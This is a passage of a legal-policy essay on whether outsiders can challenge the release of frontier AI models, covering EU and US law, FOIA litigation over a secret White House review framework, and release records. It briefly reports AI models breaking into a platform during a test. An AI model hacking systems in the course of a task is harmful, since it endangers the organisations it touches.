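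*Star Fruit* was about the Commission's power to sue a member state, whereas the AI Act gives the Commission power over companies. Competition law is arguably a better comparison, and it gives complainants more rights. In *Automec* (Case T-24/90, 1992), the Court of First Instance agreed that the Commission could set priorities and did not have to investigate every complaint. But the Commission had to examine the complaint carefully and give reasons for rejecting it, and the complainant could challenge those reasons in court.

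The software company would want the *Automec* rule to apply, and has a reasonable argument for it. The Act gives downstream providers an express right to complain, and if their complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear their views before it closes the case. The company could then try to have the closing decision annulled. The Court of Justice allowed a similar challenge in *Metro* (Case 26/76, 1977), in which a wholesaler had complained about an electronics maker's distribution system and then contested the Commission's approval of it.

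Outsiders' ability to contest a release is weakest before the Commission opens proceedings. The implementing regulation does not require a formal decision when the Commission does not act on a complaint, so there may be no decision to annul. Even a complainant who wins would probably get only a fresh examination of the complaint, while the model stays on the market.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person who complains to a data protection authority can go to court if the authority does not deal with the complaint or report on progress within three months. The AI Act has no such clause, and Steptoe describes the rights the Act gives as limited compared with those under the GDPR. If the Commission does not respond, an EU resident could still complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration but cannot overrule the Commission.

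### Commission decisions an outsider might attack

When the Commission does act, outsiders have a better chance of challenging its decisions. During an investigation, a developer can offer commitments, such as stronger safeguards, and the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Such a decision is the closest that the EU rules for models come to a public decision that a release may continue. A safety group that thought the commitments too weak would have to show direct and individual concern, and would almost certainly fail. A downstream provider whose complaint had started the case could rely on *Metro*.

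Customers who lose something through the commitments can cite *Groupe Canal+* (Case C-132/19 P, 2020). The film studio Paramount had promised the Commission not to honour certain clauses in its contracts with European broadcasters. Canal+, a French broadcaster with such a contract, got the decision accepting this promise annulled because the Commission had sacrificed its contractual rights. A European company in Legion's position might argue the same if a developer settled with the Commission by agreeing to cut off the company's access. The company would need a contract that promised the access, which an ordinary chatbot user probably does not have.

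As in America, then, people whom a restriction harms are better placed than people who fear the release.

### Suing the developer in a national court

An outsider could also bypass the Commission and use existing remedies in EU and national law, including claims for damages. Under the European Commission's *Recital 170*, the right to complain does not affect these remedies.

Consumer organisations may have a more direct route. The AI Act is now among the laws covered by Directive 2020/1828, which lets approved organisations sue companies whose breaches harm, or may harm, consumers collectively. They can seek an injunction without proving that any consumer has lost money. An organisation could argue that a developer had released a model without the evaluation Article 55 requires, and ask a national court to stop the developer from supplying it to consumers.

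This would be close to a challenge to the release itself. The developer would have a serious answer, because Article 88 gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to supervise and enforce the rules for models. A national judge who halted a release could contradict a Commission that had looked at the same model and decided to do nothing. The organisation could reply that Article 88 divides work between public authorities and does not mention private lawsuits. *Muñoz* (Case C-253/00, 2002) would support the organisation, since the Court of Justice held there that a grape producer must be able to enforce EU quality rules against a rival in a civil court, because private actions made those rules more effective.

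The organisation's argument seems worth trying, but it would also have to prove its case. It would probably have seen at most a summary of the Model Report, and it can represent only consumers. A bank wanting to protect its own network would have to rely on *Muñoz* alone, and its situation is less like that case than a competing developer's would be.

### Certificates for high-risk systems

The AI Act has separate rules for *high-risk* systems. Some of these perform sensitive tasks, such as ranking job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and others are safety components of products such as machinery. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a *conformity assessment* to show that the system meets the Act's requirements.

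For most high-risk uses under the EU AI Act, the provider checks its own documents, signs a declaration that the system complies and puts it on the market. An outsider can complain to the market surveillance authority afterwards, but there is no certificate to appeal against.

Other systems need a certificate from a *notified body*, an organisation that a member state has authorised to do assessments. Many of the products fall into this group, as do biometric systems whose providers have not followed the official technical standards. This is the closest European AI law comes to the central case, although the certifier is often a private company rather than a regulator.

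The certificate can also be appealed, but the Act does not specify who may do so. Under the European Commission's *Article 44*, an appeal procedure against notified bodies' decisions, "including on conformity certificates issued, shall be available". A similar clause in EU radio equipment law, *Article 35 Appeal against decisions of notified bodies*, does not specify who may appeal either.

An outsider can argue from the wording that appeals are not only for applicants. A company seldom wants to appeal against a certificate it has received, so the reference to certificates *issued* would add little if only applicants could appeal. The drafting history is less clear. The Commission's 2021 proposal offered the appeal to "parties having a legitimate interest", and the final Act omits those words. Legislators may have wanted to open the procedure to more people, or to leave the question to national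 law.

Notified bodies are likely to read the clause more narrowly. In ISO/IEC 17000, the international standard that defines their terms, an appeal comes from the organisation whose product the body is assessing, and an objection from anyone else is a complaint. A company might also appeal against its own certificate, for example because it covers fewer uses than the company asked for. A notified body would therefore probably refuse an outsider's appeal, and the outsider would then need a national court to hold that the Act entitles outsiders to one.

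A complaint to a notified body could still lead to action against a system's certificate. If the body finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem in time, and it must give reasons. A hospital with good evidence of a fault could send that evidence to the body and ask it to act. The hospital would not control the outcome, but losing the certificate would put the provider's right to sell the product at risk, and few of the other routes can do that.

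A victim might also sue the notified body for damages. In *Schmitt* (Case C-219/15, 2017), a German woman who had received defective breast implants sued TÜV Rheinland, which had certified the manufacturer's quality system. The Court of Justice accepted that notified bodies' duties exist partly to protect patients, but held that national law determines when a careless body is liable.

None of this will matter much for a while, because the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most high-risk duties. It cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national assessment arrangements. Modulos, a company that sells compliance software, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Systems already on sale by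 then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The duties of model developers were not delayed, so the high-risk rules, which offer the better-defined appeal, will start later than those duties.

### California and New York

American states have gone further than the EU in making reports public, but not in letting outsiders contest a release. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) writes that state AI statutes impose duties to report, assess or disclose, but don't create a power to halt a system that is already running. He surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe and Asia and found binding requirements about stopping a system in only seven.

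California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earn over $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework, as well as a *transparency report* before or at the same time as they release a new model. In the report, they must summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. The public can read the report, but a company can comply by publishing it on launch day, so outsiders may get no time to object before the release.

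SB 53 also gives a company's own safety policy some legal force. A large developer that breaks its published framework, or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If OpenAI's published framework ruled out a release and the company went ahead, it would be breaking the law. But the company can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

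New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027 and follows the same pattern. Large developers must publish a framework and transparency reports, and must tell the state about serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have regulated releases directly, by forbidding developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban. Even under the original bill, only the attorney general could have enforced it.

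Neither law gives private persons a right to sue over a release, and outsiders cannot make an attorney general bring a case, just as the banana trader could not make the Commission sue France. In both states, outsiders can contest only the report.

General consumer law may offer a way to challenge a false transparency report. California's Unfair Competition Law lets a person who has lost money because of an unlawful business practice ask for an injunction. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the state's Supreme Court allowed such a claim based on a banking statute that gave private persons no right to sue. A law firm that paid for a model because of such a report could try to base a similar claim on SB 53. The developer would reply that the legislature had left enforcement to the attorney general, but SB 53 expressly reserves only the civil penalty. In New York, the firm could rely on the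 state's ban on deceptive business practices if the report had misled ordinary customers.

These claims require a false or missing report and a plaintiff who has lost something. If an honest report disclosed an alarming risk, the customer could not claim to have been deceived, and the company could still release the model. A judge who found the report false would be more likely to order a correction or a refund than to take the model off the market.

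### Audits and certificates in Illinois and California

Illinois's SB 315 adds an audit requirement that starts in 2028. An auditor can compare a developer's claims with its internal records, which a reader of a transparency report cannot do. But this requirement does not by itself let outsiders sue over a careless audit. When a statute has no provision on private lawsuits, Illinois courts infer a right to sue only if the plaintiff belongs to the group the statute protects and the statute would not work properly without such lawsuits. A hospital might meet the first condition but would struggle with the second if a public official could already enforce the law.

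As introduced by State Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general authorise private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but a developer sued over an injury or damaged property could have used the certificate as a defence.

The arrangement would have given outsiders little say when it mattered most to them. They might have been able to challenge the attorney general's choice of certifier, since that is a public decision, but the certifier, a private body, would then have approved individual models. A hospital harmed by a certified model could have first learned of the certificate when the defendant used it as a defense in the hospital's lawsuit.

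## Public access to evaluation and release records

Suppose a hospital suspects that a developer retrained its model after a regulator had certified it. To prove a defect, the hospital has to know which version the regulator tested. To prove an injury in an American federal court, it also has to explain how the defect endangers its own network, which is hard without knowing what the retrained model can do. Federal courts dismiss complaints that do not allege plausible facts, often before the agency has handed over its file, so the hospital cannot wait until after it sues to look for the evidence.

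People outside a secret process may not even know that officials have made a decision. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) states, "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify." Developers seldom have this problem. Anthropic, for example, knew what the government had done to it, so it could sue and then obtain the four-page memorandum behind the ban.

A right to see documents is easier to use than a right to challenge a release. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can ask a federal agency for its records without giving a reason, and a refusal counts as enough of an injury to sue. But FOIA covers only records that an agency holds, so no one can use it to get a file that only OpenAI has.

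### What belongs in a release record

A full release record would connect the tests to the decision, so that a reader could follow one from the other.

| Item | Contents | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A unique code for the tested version and for the released one | Whether the public got the version that the testers examined |
| Test conditions | Which safeguards were on, what tools the model had and how many attempts it got | Whether the tests resemble the product |
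| Results | Every result, including failed and repeated tests, with the scoring rules | Whether the developer reported only its best figures |
| Outside evaluations | Who tested the model, what access they had and what they concluded, in their own words | Whether the developer summarised them fairly |
| Standard | The level of risk the decider would accept, set before testing | Whether the decider lowered the bar afterwards |
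| Decision | Who decided, when, and who disagreed | Whether the right person decided, and when any deadline began |
| Reasons | Why the results met the standard, and what evidence would change that view | Whether the decision follows from the findings |
| Conditions | Who may use the model, for what, and with which safeguards | Whether the developer keeps to them |
| Later changes | Further training, corrected results and exceptions | Whether the report is out of date |

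System cards give the most detail on evaluation results and the least on the standard for release, the release decision and the reasons for it. An outsider who had those last three for both GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra could tell whether OpenAI had fixed the fault or lowered its standard.

The missing items are also among the safest to publish, because the arguments for secrecy apply mainly to the test conditions and results. A hacker gains nothing from the name of the person who approved a model. The version code could be a *hash*, a short string computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. It would show whether two versions match without revealing how the model works.

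### The lawsuit over the White House framework

The main American attempt to get such records concerns the secret framework for voluntary government review under Executive Order 14409. On 7 August 2026 the non-profit Protect Democracy sent its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the export-control bureau BIS. The request sought the framework's text and legal authority, and the names of the companies involved. It also sought the participation terms, company names and legal authority for GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which government and industry share information about software flaws.

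Protect Democracy wanted the agencies to hurry because developers release new models every few weeks, so the records could soon be useless. The *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) reports that ONCD replied on 17 August and that the group appealed the next day. The group sued all four agencies on 1 September. Its *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asked the court to order a search by 15 September and the release of the records by 30 September.

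The science office soon produced 132 pages, but they were almost entirely blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The pages did show that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, had taken part in the discussions.

In a joint report to the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms the government had given to AI companies, the documents identifying "trusted partners", and the records on legal authority. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes a September agreement between the two sides, after which the administration declined to produce key documents.

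The refusal came on 30 October in a letter from ONCD on behalf of all four agencies. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the agencies withheld all 30 records they had found, 60 pages in total, and said they could not release even part of any record. With the letter came a *Vaughn index*, a list that describes each withheld document and gives the reason for withholding it. The records were:

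- a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, which the government offered as its record on legal authority;
- 28 messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, naming trusted partners cleared for early access to a model.

The index lists no GOLD EAGLE terms. Protect Democracy could therefore also ask the judge whether the agencies had searched properly.

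The index is useful to outsiders even without the documents. The earliest message predates the framework by five weeks, so officials were apparently clearing partners before finishing the written rules. The government also says the names come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted, which suggests that developers propose partners and officials approve them. A business left off the list now knows of 28 messages that might help it prove that officials, not just the developer, kept it out.

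Protect Democracy received a refusal in twelve weeks, which is quick for a FOIA request. CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege* reports that the Justice Department told another non-profit to expect to wait 620 days for a single memo. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by 6 November.

The group also excluded the classified benchmarks and thresholds from its request. If it won everything it requested, the public would learn how the review works and who gets early access, but would not see any test results.

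### Whether the exemptions will hold

The agencies rely on four of FOIA's nine exemptions. A court considers an agency's refusal afresh, reads the exemptions narrowly and makes the agency justify using them. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado applied this test to eight pages of Justice Department emails. The judge can read the disputed records in private, and 60 pages would not take long. If part of a document is exempt, the agency must still release whatever it can reasonably separate from that part.

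Exemption 1 covers properly classified national security information, and the government claims that it covers the framework and the 28 messages. ONCD warns in its letter of "grave damage to national security". Yet when a White House official explained on 3 August why the administration would not publish the framework, the official reportedly said that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean officials would broadcast them.

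That remark probably won't defeat the exemption, because courts look for an official disclosure and the official was anonymous. Officials may also classify a document after someone has requested it, but only if a senior official is personally involved. Protect Democracy can therefore ask who classified the framework, when they did so, and how companies received classified material. Judges usually defer to an agency's detailed explanation on national security, so the group may have its best chance if the explanation is vague.

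*Exemption 3* covers information that another statute protects. The Justice Department's *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability Inc. v. ODNI* (2025) summarises a case in which that statute protected intelligence sources and methods, so the court asked whether disclosure would reveal any. In Protect Democracy's case, the statute is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that companies share with the government. Rules written by officials and a customer list do not seem to be either of these, so this seems the weakest of the four claims.

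*Exemption 4* covers confidential commercial information obtained from outside the government, and the agencies claim it for the 28 messages. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), the Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use. An agency no longer has to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm if the owner customarily and actually keeps the information private.

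Customer lists usually meet that test. But the decision to clear a partner came from the government, not a company, and a partner's early access is no longer secret once the partner has announced it. A court could order the agencies to release the dates, the wording and any selection criteria while letting them black out the names. A business would then still not learn whether its rival is on the list.

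Exemption 5 covers internal documents that would be privileged in a lawsuit. The agencies invoke the privileges for deliberations, legal advice and presidential communications. The deliberative privilege protects discussion before a decision, but the framework appears to be final. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975), the Supreme Court held that this privilege does not let agencies keep secret the rules they actually apply. The government has a much stronger claim for the draft order, because it is a draft and, according to the index, includes discussion of legal authorities with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel.

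The presidential privilege is a bigger obstacle because it can also cover final documents. CBS News reports that courts treat it as harder to overcome than the other privileges. This autumn a judge rejected the deliberative and attorney-client claims for a legal memo on military strikes against boats but was still considering the presidential claim. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who has filed his own request for the framework, said in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that ONCD and the other agencies "do not have executive privilege". His claim is too broad, because the privilege can cover advice to the President wherever the document is kept.

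Still, the President had told departments to write this framework for use with companies, not to give him advice. In *Center for Effective Government v. State Department* (2013), a federal judge ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that officials had circulated widely within the government. Protect Democracy says the government shared the framework with selected AI companies. If it did, the agencies would also struggle to call the framework an internal document. Protect Democracy seems to have a reasonable chance of getting the framework if it can overcome the classification claim, some chance of getting parts of the messages, and little chance of getting the draft order.

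### A testing centre that stopped publishing

FOIA matters more when agencies stop publishing voluntarily. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used to publish some of its model assessments, including a September 2025 assessment of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter about reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* that the reported instruction came in the days after the President signed the executive order.

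The instruction is known only from press reports, but there is better evidence that publication stopped. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* said in November that the centre, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Two former officials told the agency that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear this arrangement could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think closer ties to the President could bring more money. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

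The centre's assessments are advisory, so a court would probably refuse to review them even if they were public. Outsiders could still use them as evidence. An independent finding that a model can break into hospital networks would help a hospital show that a release threatened it, and would let readers compare the developer's system card with someone else's tests. An outsider could request an unpublished assessment under FOIA, but the government would probably cite Exemption 4 to withhold anything the developer had supplied in confidence.

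### Access to the European Commission's files

The European Commission will hold the Model Reports of companies that sign its Code of Practice. These reports are much fuller than American system cards. Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens, and anyone living or based in the EU, a right to request documents from the EU institutions without giving a reason. The Commission normally has 15 working days to reply, which it can extend by another 15. An applicant who is refused can ask the Commission to reconsider and then go to the General Court. The applicant does not have to meet the *Plaumann* test for standing, because the refusal is addressed to them.

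The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security, however great the public interest in the document. Under the exceptions for commercial interests, investigations and unfinished decisions, it must still disclose the document if there is an *overriding public interest*. A general appeal to transparency or safety is not usually enough. The hospital would have to explain why it needs this report, for example because the developer has offered the same model for use in emergency departments. The Commission must also consider releasing part of a document.

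Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to keep information they obtain under the Act confidential, protecting trade secrets, source code, investigations and security interests. Articles 53 and 55 expressly apply this duty to what model developers submit. Article 78 does not expressly override the public access rules in Regulation 1049/2001. In *Commission v Agrofert* (Case C-404/10 P, 2012), a dispute over merger files, the Court of Justice said that when neither those rules nor a specialised regime takes priority, institutions must apply each in a way compatible with the other.

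In practice, that compromise favoured secrecy. The Court let the Commission apply a *general presumption* that disclosing merger documents would cause harm, without examining each one. It has accepted similar presumptions for state subsidy and cartel files. The Commission would probably seek one for Model Reports, at least during an investigation. The applicant could reply that a routinely required report, submitted when no investigation is open, is more like a drug company's study. The Court has given such studies much less protection.

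### What medicines and food regulators publish

In *PTC Therapeutics* (Case C-175/18 P, 2020), the maker of Translarna, a treatment for a muscle-wasting disease, tried to stop the European Medicines Agency (EMA) from giving another company a clinical study report. The EMA had removed some details, such as batch numbers and dates that might identify patients, but PTC wanted the whole report kept secret. Advocate General Hogan advised the Court to accept a general presumption of confidentiality. The Court declined and held that the EMA could examine the document itself. PTC had to identify the passages it wanted withheld and explain how releasing each one would harm it, but it had not done so.

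Under this rule, an AI developer would find it much harder to keep information secret than if it could mark a whole report confidential. It might have good reasons to hide how it trained a model, but it would struggle to explain how a competitor could profit from knowing that the model failed a safety test.

The EMA also publishes clinical reports on its own initiative, under a policy it adopted in 2014. It releases them after the decision on the medicine, even when the company withdraws the application or the EU refuses it. It largely suspended the programme in 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, and began a phased restart in 2023. A voluntary publication policy can therefore be suspended because an agency is short of staff, as well as because a government changes its policy.

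American drug regulators have moved towards publishing their refusals. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides not to approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a *complete response letter* explaining why. For decades it generally kept these letters confidential. In July 2025 it published more than 200, mostly about products it had since approved. That September it added 89 more, including some about products still unapproved, and promised to publish new ones promptly. An earlier FDA study found that companies' own announcements about such letters left out 85% of the agency's concerns about safety and effectiveness.

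GPT-6.1 Astra is the nearest AI equivalent of a refused drug, but OpenAI made the decision to shelve it, so there was no regulator's letter to publish. The FDA study suggests that if a government did review models before release, it should publish its own reasons rather than rely on the developer to summarise them.

European food law comes closest to giving outsiders an early view of the evidence. Regulation 2019/1381, which the EU adopted after a campaign over the weedkiller glyphosate, has applied since March 2021. It requires companies seeking approval for products such as food additives or pesticide ingredients to submit their studies to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). EFSA publishes the studies early in its assessment and asks the public whether other relevant evidence exists. Companies can keep some details confidential, such as parts of the manufacturing process, if they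 show that disclosure could seriously harm them.

Companies and laboratories must also tell EFSA about the studies before the work begins. This stops a company from running five studies and submitting only the best one. An AI regulator could keep a similar register of planned evaluations, which would let outsiders see whether a developer had repeated a test until the model passed. Food law still does not let outsiders sue over EFSA's opinion, but they get the studies and can comment before the final decision.

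These comparisons are a better answer to the trade-secret objection than to the security one. A rival might use the results of a drug trial but a criminal is unlikely to, whereas a report showing how a model broke into a network could help both. AI regulators can therefore reasonably withhold more than medicines regulators do, but the extra secrecy should cover only the dangerous details.

### What AI authorities could safely publish

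Critics across the political spectrum object to the framework's secrecy. In a September letter released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition that included the Center for Democracy and Technology asked the government to publish the framework. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works". The administration's defenders have cited national security and the fact that the framework is still changing. The second reason is weak because an agency can publish a dated version and replace it later, as OpenAI did when it revised the GPT-6 Astra card.

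De Mooy's proposals begin with public thresholds for review. She points out that the government has long published limits in export rules, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods classified. An attacker learns very little from knowing that a model qualifies for review, and a government threshold contains no company's trade secrets. However, a developer could train a model to fall just below the threshold. De Mooy accepts that computing power, the usual measure, is easy to get round because later training can make a model more capable without crossing the limit. She would use it only as an initial screen, alongside tests for dangerous abilities.

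She also wants the government to publish the duration and outcome of reviews, with annual statistics and a prompt notice whenever a review leads to a restriction. Under her proposal, outcomes range from clearance to a restriction under a named legal power, each with written reasons. A notice that a model is too dangerous to release might encourage criminals to try to steal it, although they would usually learn as much from the developer's own announcement. Publishing before launch could also reveal a company's product plans, so the regulator might reasonably wait until the company releases the model or decides to abandon it. A challenger with six weeks to sue needs a notice about the particular model that gives the date of the decision, since annual statistics would be little use.

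*Summaries with redactions* carry more risk because they describe the tests. Nobody should publish a working attack or the exact prompt that defeats a safeguard, and secret test questions lose their value if developers can train on them. But the results can often be disclosed without the method. For example, OpenAI disclosed GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate against Chrome flaws, and a reader can assess the danger from that figure without the attack code. Trade secrets are also easier to remove from results than from an account of how the developer trained the model.

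The greater danger is that officials will black out almost everything, as they did in the 132 pages from the White House science office. California's SB 53 has a useful safeguard, which requires a developer that removes material from its published documents to describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of material it removed and why, and to keep the full version for five years. An outsider could then at least contest a specific reason for secrecy, if someone independent can compare the two versions.

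A *log of waivers* would record each time the authority extended a review or excused itself from reporting. De Mooy proposes such a log for reporting failures, but a regulator could also log tests it had skipped. Disclosing that nobody had tested a model's resistance to jailbreaks might tempt attackers to try some, so the regulator could delay that entry until it had run the test. Otherwise the log would contain almost nothing an attacker or competitor could use. An outsider could also use the log as evidence in court that a compulsory test is missing.

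Delaying the release of details makes sense when they are dangerous only for a while. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it publicly. The same approach would work for a flaw in a model's safeguards that the developer can repair, but not for an ability built into a model whose weights are public.

A 90-day delay would also be too long for most challenges. It would outlast an English six-week limit, and OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra in less than 90 days. A legislature could start the time limit when the record becomes public, but by then the model might be obsolete. Courts already handle trade secrets by letting a party's lawyers and experts read documents under an order not to disclose them. Before release, a regulator could give similar access to a hospital's security experts, who could check the dangerous details while everyone else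 read the summary.

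## Should outsiders be able to challenge a release?

Neither the United States nor the EU gives outsiders a clear right to contest the release of a model. The argument for creating one is that a release can harm people who had no part in the decision, and courts can correct a bad approval only if somebody sues. The developer and the authority that reviews the model may both want it released, so on this argument somebody else must be able to sue.

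### The case for outsider review

A release can harm strangers, such as a bank whose attacker used the model, but the bank can already sue for damages, and Congress may make that easier. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would make operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking. A damages case lets a court judge what a model did instead of predicting what it might do. A right to challenge releases would not have helped Hugging Face, because OpenAI's models broke into its platform during a test.

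Damages work much less well for the largest harms. The main safety bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The developer may be unable to pay for such a disaster, and money would not bring back the people who died. People exposed to such a risk have good reason to want a hearing before the release.

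It is less clear that a reviewing authority would favour release. In 2026 the American government took Fable 5 off the market and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which is not how a captured regulator behaves. But officials with the power to punish a company could also use it to favour a competitor. The Center for American Progress imagines a president blocking one company's model while allowing the release of a competitor's, perhaps one in which his family has invested. Sexton (2026) warns in *Check Before Launch*, written for the think tank Third Way, that politicised decisions could let more dangerous models reach the market. Outsiders need to show only that the authority sometimes leans towards release, because developers will challenge only the decisions that are too strict.

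Lax decisions can also be corrected outside the courts. Congress can hold hearings, and journalists can expose a botched test. State attorneys general can sue, and they make better plaintiffs than most because they have investigators and no product to sell. But they choose their cases, and the FRONTIER Act would give them powers against developers, not against a federal regulator that fails to act.

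American law makes it hard to sue over a government agency's failure to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using drugs for lethal injections, a use the agency had never approved. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court held that courts should normally presume they cannot review a decision not to enforce. A law that required the regulator to approve each model would avoid this problem, because the approval would be an action that courts could review.

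The earlier steps of the argument show that somebody independent should be able to sue, but not that anybody should. A public advocate might do the job better than a crowd of volunteers, and in the United States, Congress cannot let people sue in federal court without an injury. Still, some people besides the developer, chosen because the model endangers them or because they know how to test it, should be able to contest an approval.

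### How much delay lawsuits cause

Delay is the most serious practical objection, and England has measured it for large infrastructure projects. In February 2024 the prime minister asked the barrister Lord Banner whether lawsuits were unduly delaying infrastructure such as roads and power lines. Banner (2024), in *Independent review into legal challenges against Nationally Significant Infrastructure Projects*, counted 34 challenges under the Planning Act 2008, 30 of them to approvals. By May 2024 challengers had won four of those 30, two because the other side conceded, and a few cases were still undecided.

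The High Court took an average of 39 weeks from filing to judgment when it decided whether to allow the case and then held a separate full hearing. When it combined the two steps, the average was 35 weeks, and the fastest judgment took 26. A Court of Appeal judgment took about 40 more weeks, or 33 in cases since 2020. National Highways, the state company that runs England's main roads, told Banner that lawsuits had added between £66 million and £121 million to the cost of each affected scheme.

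Only four of the 30 challenges succeeded, but many had enough merit to go forward. Claimants need a judge's permission to proceed, which requires an arguable case with a realistic prospect of success. Of the 27 challenges to approvals that had got past the permission stage or were partway through it, 19 won permission on at least some grounds. Banner thought many claimants were disguising their disagreement with a project as a legal argument, but he found no convincing reason to restrict standing. He preferred to speed up the courts, for example by cutting claimants' chances to get permission from three to two or one.

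The timings are the most useful figures for AI, and they are discouraging. Even the fastest English judgment would have come long after OpenAI had replaced GPT-6 Astra, although these cases went mostly to specialist planning judges with official time targets.

The cost figures hardly apply to AI releases. A lawsuit makes a road more expensive when it causes the builder to miss the season for a wildlife survey or pay contractors it cannot use. Many promoters also wait for the case to finish before they buy the land. An AI developer could keep selling its model throughout the case, so a lawsuit would cost it little unless a court suspended the release. A legislature can restrict such suspensions and still let outsiders sue.

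The success rate for AI challenges is hard to predict. Thirty cases is a small sample, and Banner warns that he is not a statistician. English projects also go through a public examination, where opponents can point out mistakes before the minister decides. A regulator that tested models in private would not get this help and might make more errors, but challengers would also find those errors harder to discover.

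The number of lawsuits could differ too. Opponents challenged roughly 22% of English decisions, and Banner has little doubt that limits on the costs a losing claimant must pay have encouraged them. Those limits come from the Aarhus Convention and would not normally cover an AI case, which could mean fewer lawsuits. But a popular model could give thousands of organisations something to complain about, whereas a new road threatens the people along its route.

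### Secrets, judges, rivals and speech

A court that reviews a model's tests may have to handle instructions for attacking computer networks. Governments already litigate over material this sensitive. Since the late 1990s, Britain has used *special advocates*, security-cleared lawyers who read secret evidence on behalf of someone who isn't allowed to see it. After reading it, they generally can't discuss the case with that person without permission.

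This can be very unfair to a terrorism suspect, who may be the only person able to explain why he visited a certain flat. A hospital challenging an AI test would lose much less, because its case would depend on knowing how to test models, not on private facts about the hospital. But its advocate would need a cleared technical expert, and few people outside AI developers and the government have both the clearance and the skill.

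Judges rarely know how to test a model. The FRONTIER Act would make their job harder because its assessors would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a calculation no judge is well placed to redo. But judges can spot procedural errors, such as a test of the wrong version, and these are the errors an outsider is most likely to prove.

A specialist tribunal could examine the evidence more closely. Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal seats economists and business experts beside a legally trained chair. Banner considered reserving infrastructure cases for four to six judges with special experience, but thought the arguments did not yet justify it. The argument for specialists is stronger for AI, where the experience of a planning judge or a general judge would help much less.

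Competitors might sue just to slow a rival down. They have money and the easiest claim to standing of any outsider. A badly drafted limit on standing could make this worse. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2025) would restrict lawsuits over certain energy projects to the applicant and people facing "direct and irreparable economic harm". An association could sue only if every member met that test. Applied to AI, this rule would favor rival developers and exclude almost every safety group.

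Banner answers complaints about claimants' motives by saying that a successful claim shows the decision was unlawful, whoever brought it. That is right, but it does not help a developer that loses six weeks to an unsuccessful claim. British takeover law offers a better answer. In *Datafin* (1987), the Court of Appeal held that it could review decisions of the Takeover Panel, a private body that regulates company takeovers. The court expected that it would usually let the takeover go ahead and correct the Panel's legal mistakes afterwards, which leaves a rival with little to gain from suing. A legislature could apply the same approach to competitors' claims while letting people in physical or financial danger ask for the release to be suspended.

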